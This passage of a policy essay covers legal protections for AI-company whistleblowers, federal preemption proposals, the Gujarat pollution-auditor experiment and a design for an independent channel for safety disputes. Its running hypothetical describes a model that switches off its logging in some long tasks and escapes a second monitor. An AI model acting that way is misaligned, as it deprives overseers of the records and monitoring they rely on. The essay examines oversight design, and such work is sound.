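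The EU's directive is the only law in the table that can protect a worker who goes public. She may go public if, for example, the authorities fail to act in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent or that the authorities would not deal with it. European companies generally have to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. But these rights belong to people whose work falls under the law of an EU country, so an engineer in California can't assume she has them just because the model she works on is sold in Paris.

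### Proposals to override state law

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding some federal funds from states that have them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states." He was right that a president generally can't cancel a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one by passing a federal law.

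In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft act took whistleblower protections from earlier bipartisan bills but could also have displaced three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would override so much state law.

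Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Anthropic's own draft bill would also require developers to protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department, and would have federal law override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Technology groups argue that different rules in each state are too great a burden. The draft drew much criticism that autumn. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the company confirmed it was circulating the draft and called its policies "sensible."

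Anthropic's draft AI bill would let states keep their own whistleblower laws and would favour state powers where the wording is unclear, according to Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, quoted in Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He was defending the draft after critics said it would replace almost all of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes several of these critics. It also quotes Anthropic's June framework, under which Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

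Cimino's assurance has some value, but less than it first appears. A covered employee could still report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general. But SB 53 also protects her when she reports a breach of its transparency rules, and the draft would remove many of those rules. If California can no longer require a company to follow its published framework, ignoring the framework may no longer be a state violation she can report. California's older law also protects reports of federal violations, so she could probably report a breach of the replacement rules, but her protection would depend on how demanding Congress had made them.

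Politico reported in November that Trahan was reworking a later bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws less strict than its own rules. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes. Under Trahan's version, workers would probably keep any protections in SB 53 that were stricter than the federal law.

### An evaluator who goes to the state

A hypothetical evaluator at a large frontier developer in San Francisco tests whether models can help someone make a biological weapon. She finds that a new model gives expert-level help that is not publicly available elsewhere. Her manager thinks the safeguards will prevent misuse and plans to launch. She reports her results to the California attorney general, and three weeks later the company fires her for poor performance.

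SB 53 suits her case well. Assessing this risk is her job, the law protects reports to the attorney general, and a biological weapon could kill far more than 50 people. She needs to show only that she had reasonable cause to believe the danger existed, not that the model will cause a disaster. The company's confidentiality agreement can't bar her report. Her lawyer could ask for a temporary order within days, and if her last review was excellent, the company would have trouble producing clear and convincing evidence that her performance was the real reason for its action against her.

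Her claim would be weaker if she sent her results to the Office of Emergency Services instead. She might reasonably do so, because the office also takes reports about critical safety incidents from members of the public. But SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to that office, so she would have to rely on California's older law, which requires reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken a law.

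She should also be careful about which files she takes with her. A federal law gives people immunity for confidentially disclosing trade secrets to officials or lawyers, but only if they do it to report a suspected violation of law. If the model is dangerous but legal, that immunity may not apply. She would be safer describing the results and telling the attorney general which records to request.

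Even if an employee wins her case, the company may still launch the model on the planned date. She would have her job back, but her manager might no longer invite her to meetings.

### A contractor who goes to a research group

A staffing agency sends a contractor to the same company to test its models. The company has pledged in a blog post to run a particular safety test before every launch. He sees the company skip the test, reports this to a nonprofit that studies AI risks, and loses his contract when the company finds out.

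SB 53 almost certainly doesn't protect him. It isn't clear that he is the company's employee, the research group is not among the recipients the law lists, and a promise in a blog post is not a legal duty unless the company also put it in its published framework. He might argue that the company was legally his joint employer, but he would still have told the wrong people. The company could also sue him for breaking his confidentiality agreement.

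The pledge could also matter because SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If the skipped test concerned such a risk and the company announced that it had run the test, the attorney general could act on the contractor's information and investigate, but would have no power under SB 53 to restore the contract.

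The other laws wouldn't clearly help him. New York's law and the federal bill cover contractors, but not conversations with a research group. The EU's directive also covers contractors and sometimes protects public disclosures, but a private tip to researchers doesn't easily fit its rules. The directive would also protect him only if skipping the test breached the AI Act.

The contractor would probably have been safer telling a government agency, but he may have had a good reason to choose the research group. Its staff might have understood within an hour why the skipped test mattered, and could have checked whether the model showed the fault. SB 53 does not require the attorney general to employ anyone who could do that.

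### What the White House Accord adds

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four commitments. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, empower an internal team to check that the controls work, use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and give an independent board committee oversight of the whole system.

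The board committee could help employees who want to raise a warning, because it would receive reports from the teams that run the controls as well as from the auditors. Bad news might then reach a director without passing through the executive who wants to launch. But the commitment covers reports from teams, so a researcher whose own team leader disagrees with her gains no right to speak to the committee.

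None of the four commitments mentions retaliation, confidentiality agreements or individual employees. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding." Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The signatories accept that turning the steps into law "may make sense" as the technology develops. Until a legislature does so, an employee can't sue her company if it fails to appoint an auditor or if its board committee ignores her.

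A company that publicly claims to keep these promises does take on some legal risk in California. If it announced that an outside auditor had approved its controls against catastrophic cyberattacks when no audit had happened, the announcement could be the kind of misleading statement that SB 53 forbids. A covered employee who knew the truth could report it to the attorney general, with the same protection against dismissal as the evaluator.

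## Ways to make a channel less dependent on the company

A court may give the researcher her job back months after the launch, but it can't get her two thousand tests run before the launch. For that, the company would have to change who chooses, pays and supplies the people who review her concern. The strongest evidence that such changes work comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

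### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits each factory three times a year, measures the pollution from its chimneys and drains, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Under the original rules, each factory picked its own auditor and negotiated the price. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480), although auditing a textile mill properly cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

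Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Of 473 factories around Gujarat's two largest cities, the economists randomly placed 233 under new rules for two years and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The economists assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
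- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, accuracy affected pay. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of factories broke the legal limit for particulate pollution, but 59 percent actually did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

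The new rules reduced such false readings by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more accurately at the factories that hadn't hired them, so the improvement came from the rules and not from finding more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by a research network the economists belong to, reports a 28 percent reduction. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories that were under the old rules. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though the economists had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

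The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories. An honest report changed a factory's behaviour when its owners expected someone to act on it. At an AI company, an honest investigator may change nothing if they report only to the vice-president who promised the launch date.

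### Why payment alone doesn't explain the result

The experiment can't show how much the central fund achieved by itself, because every factory in the treatment group got the whole package and 473 factories were too few to test each part separately.

The higher flat fee might have achieved very little on its own. It was about 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the numbers. Without the repeat visits, an auditor could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. If factories had still chosen their auditors, those known for leniency would still have won customers, even with some rechecking.

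There is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have caused the jump.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors and fixed fees across the state in 2015, using software so that officials couldn't choose the auditors. But by 2019 it still hadn't introduced independent rechecks at the factories, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a nonprofit that helped fund the study. A former official said the regulator had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable." 3ie suspects the obstacle was a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The 80 percent figure therefore applies to a set of rules that the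 state had only partly adopted.

The Gujarat results are not evidence that moving investigators' salaries into an independent fund would work at an AI company if nothing else changed. The comparison is also better for the stage of a dispute that establishes the facts than for the stage that judges how serious they are. A second team can repeat a pollution reading or the logging test, but no measurement can settle whether a model that switches off its logging in 15 percent of long tasks is too dangerous to sell.

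### Lessons from NASA, Boeing and Meta

Three large organisations have tried to give reviewers some independence from the people whose work they check. Each left management in control of something important:

| Arrangement | Who controls the money | Who controls the evidence | Who has authority | What still failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's independent engineers, as proposed after the Columbia accident | NASA headquarters | The engineers do their own hazard analysis | The engineers decide on technical requirements and waivers | Pressure over schedules affected how NASA classified a later failure |
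| Boeing employees who act for the aviation regulator | Boeing | Mostly Boeing | The regulator, which delegates it to them | Managers put pressure on them |
| Meta's Oversight Board | A trust that Meta finances | Mostly Meta | The board on single posts, Meta on policy | Meta gave incomplete information and changed major policies by itself |

In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke apart during re-entry, killing seven astronauts. Foam had damaged its wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage. The shuttle programme was responsible for cost and schedule, but it could also waive its own technical requirements. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB recommendations* (2003) called for an independent engineering authority with "complete control" over requirements and waivers, according to the report's summary as published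 by Spaceflight Now. The investigators wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, as the aviation journalist Warwick reported.

NASA had earlier tried a weaker arrangement, in which the human space flight programme funded the agency's reliability office. Chapter 7 of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (volume 1) describes this office, which operated in the early 1960s and had disappeared from NASA's organisation charts by 1963.

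NASA later gave engineers outside its programmes this kind of authority, but schedule pressure still affected other decisions. In 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule developed faults on its first flight with astronauts, and NASA returned it to Earth without its crew. ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026) reports that Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said the agency should have classed the flight as a serious mishap from the start. He blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing involved and flights on schedule. NASA said investigators had found hardware failures, leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns. Boeing replied that it had made substantial technical progress and "driven significant cultural changes," according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*.

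The Starliner case shows that controlling waivers isn't enough if someone else decides how serious an event is. It doesn't show that the independent engineers failed. The decision about seriousness affects how thoroughly anyone investigates an event, and OpenAI makes a similar decision when it sorts reports into misconduct and safety concerns.

Boeing's arrangement had a different weakness. The US Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some Boeing employees to inspect and approve work on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House of Representatives committee investigated. Its 2020 report cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure,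 and 29 percent said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Some Boeing employees certify aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Congress strengthened these employees' protection in 2020, and Boeing changed who managed them. In 2024 an expert panel convened by the FAA found that the changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But the panel thought Boeing could still retaliate through salaries and the order in which it would furlough staff. A safety officer at an AI company could likewise have a veto over launches and still depend on an executive for next year's pay rise.

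Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to keep or remove posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. Members serve three-year terms and the trustees can't remove them over their rulings, so Meta can't easily punish a member for an unwelcome decision.

The Oversight Board still depends on Meta for information. In 2021 it complained that the company had not been "fully forthcoming" about a system that gave prominent users' posts special treatment. Its authority is also narrow. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's policy recommendations. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised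 Meta for acting hastily and outside the company's normal procedure.

### Matching remedies to forms of dependence

An outside investigator has little independence if the executive she investigates decides whether to hire her again. Independent directors, who have no job at the company and no large business ties to it, could keep a list of qualified firms, choose one at random for each serious case, and pay it a flat fee. A second firm could check the work.

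Gujarat's 20 percent recheck rate works best when there are many cases. An investigator who distorted ten reports would have an 89 percent chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89), but one who distorted two would have only a 36 percent chance. An AI company may have only a few serious disputes a year, so the directors should have someone recheck all of them. The directors also need enough independence, so the five questions for safety review bodies apply to them too.

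The best protection against a shortage of compute is a reserve that executives can't cut. OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team shows how easily a company can scale back a vague pledge. A company should define the reserve as a fixed share of its current capacity, available every quarter, on chips at least as good as its average. It could still use some of the reserve for other work by letting other teams borrow idle processors, provided that they returned them within an hour when researchers needed them for a safety test.

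Even a protected reserve of compute can run out, so the people who manage it should record every request they refuse, including how much compute was requested, why they refused it, and what question the test would have answered. Directors could then compare these refusals with refusals of product teams' requests. The public accounts of OpenAI's Superalignment team don't include enough information to make that comparison.

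Publication deadlines would prevent the company from blocking a paper by never replying. If reviewers didn't object within 30 days, the author could submit it. Reviewers could object only to personal data, confidential training methods, or details that would help someone exploit an unfixed fault, and they would have to identify the sentences they objected to. The exception for unfixed faults should also expire. Google's security team Project Zero normally gives other companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. An AI company could accept the same limit on keeping a fault in its own model secret, while still withholding the instructions for causing it.

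The person who runs the dissent channel should serve a single fixed term, perhaps five years, with pay set in advance and no bonus tied to launches or the share price. If the company could renew the term, she would have a reason to please management as the end approached. Directors should be able to dismiss her only for listed causes, such as leaking, fraud or repeatedly missing deadlines. "Loss of confidence" shouldn't be one of them, because it could just mean that she had disagreed with the chief executive. One disadvantage is that a mediocre investigator would be hard to replace. Her staff need protection too, as Boeing's experience suggests, so directors should set their pay and guarantee them comparable jobs afterwards.

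Legal and income support helps some workers much more than others. AIWI offers grants to AI whistleblowers and connects them with free legal help. Suppose a fund paid $200,000 to any worker whose employer retaliated. For a worker with a 5 percent chance of losing $10 million in shares, the expected loss would fall only from $500,000 to $490,000. But a contractor who would lose $60,000 in pay would be fully covered. The fund would therefore help contractors and junior staff most, who often have weaker legal protection as well.

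A well-paid employee would benefit more if her shares kept vesting after she reported a concern, even if the company dismissed her. If she had $10 million left to vest evenly over four years, guaranteeing one year of vesting would protect $2.5 million. The company could make an exception if an independent investigator found serious misconduct unrelated to the report.

Some employees mainly need to know whether their worry makes sense. AIWI's Third Opinion lets them anonymously question jointly selected independent experts without revealing confidential information. The researcher could ask how many tests would distinguish a 2 percent failure rate from a 20 percent one, without mentioning the model or its logging. But the expert couldn't tell her whether she had misread the transcripts, and the advice wouldn't reach anyone with the power to delay the launch.

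Outside advice is especially useful when employees are afraid to ask questions at work. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page calling on developers to publish their policies, a former insider says managers would automatically learn who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. A company could fix this by requiring everyone to take the training, so that taking it wouldn't single anyone out.

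### A channel for the logging dispute

In this version of the earlier example, the researcher still has 3 worrying transcripts out of 40 and six days until the launch, but her company set up a better channel long before she found the fault. The company has $5 billion in annual revenue and spends $3 billion a year on compute. These figures and those below are illustrative.

The channel's annual budget of $10 million covers eight staff at an average cost of $750,000 each, $2 million for outside investigators and appeal panels, and $2 million for legal and income support. The company pays three years of this budget in advance into a trust that independent directors control. The channel also gets 0.5 percent of the company's compute, worth $15 million a year, although other teams use most of it when there are no tests to run. The budget and compute together cost at most half a percent of the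 company's revenue.

Each deadline has a consequence, so that management can't win by waiting:

| Day | What happens | If someone misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An investigator acknowledges the report within two hours, preserves the transcripts and checks for conflicts of interest. The vice-president and the researcher each write down what result would change their mind. | A backup investigator takes over. If the vice-president doesn't answer, the file records it and the tests go ahead. |
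| 2 | The reserve runs 2,000 long tasks. | Other teams give up processors until the tests finish. |
| 3 | Investigators check the results and write a finding for the vice-president and the independent directors. | The launch moves back by the length of the delay. |
| 4 | The vice-president decides and gives a written reason. | The launch waits for the decision. |
| 5 | Either side may appeal, and a panel rules within 24 hours. | The launch waits for the ruling. |

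Automatic delays can't total more than three days. Like OpenAI's ban on a "filibuster," this limit prevents reviewers from blocking a launch by never finishing their review.

The testing would fit into this schedule. If each task takes three hours and the reserve can run 500 at once, all 2,000 would take 12 hours. Software can flag the runs in which the model changed its logging. At a 15 percent failure rate, it would flag 300, and five investigators spending ten minutes on each transcript would need about ten hours to read them. They should also read a sample of the other runs, in case the software missed something.

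The written predictions on the first day take little effort and probably do more than any other step to discourage people from changing their standards after seeing the results. Suppose the vice-president wrote that he would delay the launch if the rate were above 5 percent, and the tests then find 15 percent, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. He can still change his mind, but he has to explain in writing why he no longer thinks a rate that high justifies a delay.

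The vice-president might instead have written that the rate doesn't matter because a second monitor catches everything. The investigators would then test that monitor. If it caught 240 of the 300 failures, the model would still have escaped monitoring in 60 of 2,000 tasks, or 3 percent. He and the researcher could then argue about that 3 percent, which would be much more useful than arguing about whether her original sample was too small.

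If the vice-president still wanted to launch, the employee who objected could appeal to a panel of two outside experts drawn by lot and one technical employee from another division. As in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, a surrogate could argue her case if she wished to stay anonymous. The panel could let the launch proceed, order more tests or postpone the launch by up to ten days. The board's safety committee would have to approve any longer delay, and the vice-president could appeal a postponement to that committee.

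The file would contain the report, the test results, any refused requests for compute, both written predictions, the decision and the appeal. The trust's lawyer would keep a copy that executives couldn't alter, and the company would agree beforehand not to claim legal privilege over the technical finding. The researcher would get a copy with trade secrets removed, and she could use it as evidence if the company later dismissed her.

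Each year the directors would publish the number of reports, how long they took to handle, how many appeals succeeded, and how many people left the company after reporting. AIWI recommends similar measures and cites a 2024 study in which 54 percent of 70 Dutch companies published whistleblowing statistics. A developer with four reports a year might have to combine several years of figures so that nobody could identify the people involved.

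The people who run the channel also need practice. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a US government system for urgent intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time needed to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department holds regular exercises in which it tries to deliver such messages within ten minutes. AI company directors could have someone file an invented concern without warning, then check whether the investigators met their deadlines and obtained the processors.

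### Objections

The most obvious risk is a leak, because more people would see details of an unreleased model. Investigators could work onsite under the same physical controls as embedded assessors, which Charnock and colleagues argue can be stronger than the controls on material sent to outside evaluators. They also wouldn't need to see the training code to resolve the logging dispute. Some risk would remain, but a researcher who gets an answer in five days also has less reason to take her transcripts to a journalist.

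Delay could cost the company money and let a competitor launch first. But if the company launches 12 models a year and three of them lead to unsuccessful disputes, the automatic three-day delays would add up to nine days at most. A more serious problem is an employee who saves a complaint for the night before a launch. The investigator on duty could use the three days to run a smaller test if the evidence looked credible, and could later ask the employee why she had waited. Opening the channel while the company is still training a model would prevent many of these emergencies.

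Executives may also object, often rightly, that outsiders don't understand the system. An outside expert may not know, for example, that a second monitor exists. This is why the vice-president would state his reasons before the tests and an employee would sit on the appeal panel. But familiarity can also bias judgment. Some psychologists have argued that auditors find it almost impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat results count against the strongest version of this view, because firms that had clients under the old rules reported more accurately when their incentives changed.

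Some complaints will be mistaken or made in bad faith, and testing all of them thoroughly would exhaust the reserve. The investigators could begin with 200 runs, which would give them an 87 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears in 1 percent of tasks. This would let them reject many unfounded complaints without using much of the reserve. But they would have only an 18 percent chance of seeing a fault that appears in 0.1 percent of tasks, so if a rare fault could do great harm, they should run the larger test even if the first one finds nothing. An employee who turns out to be wrong shouldn't suffer for it unless she knowingly lied.

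The hardest objection to answer is that a channel independent of management will depend on somebody else. An outside investigator who hopes for repeat contracts can be as cautious as an employee. Choosing investigators by lottery reduces the problem, but few organisations can test the most capable models, so the same three or four might get all the work. Nonprofits that advise workers for free have to raise money from someone, and a donor may own shares in one AI company or want to discredit another. These nonprofits could publish their donors' names and limit how much each donor gives.

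Government money carries a similar risk. Gujarat's regulator belonged to a state government eager for industrial growth, and the audits began only after a court ordered them. A government that wants its country to win an AI race may be as reluctant as the vice-president to hear that a model isn't ready.

An endowment would give the channel the most security. If it earned 4 percent a year after inflation, the company would need to set aside $250 million to provide $10 million a year indefinitely. That is nearly twice what Meta first gave its Oversight Board and 5 percent of the hypothetical company's annual revenue. Funding the channel three years in advance would cost much less, but the head of the channel would have to ask the company for more money in the third year.
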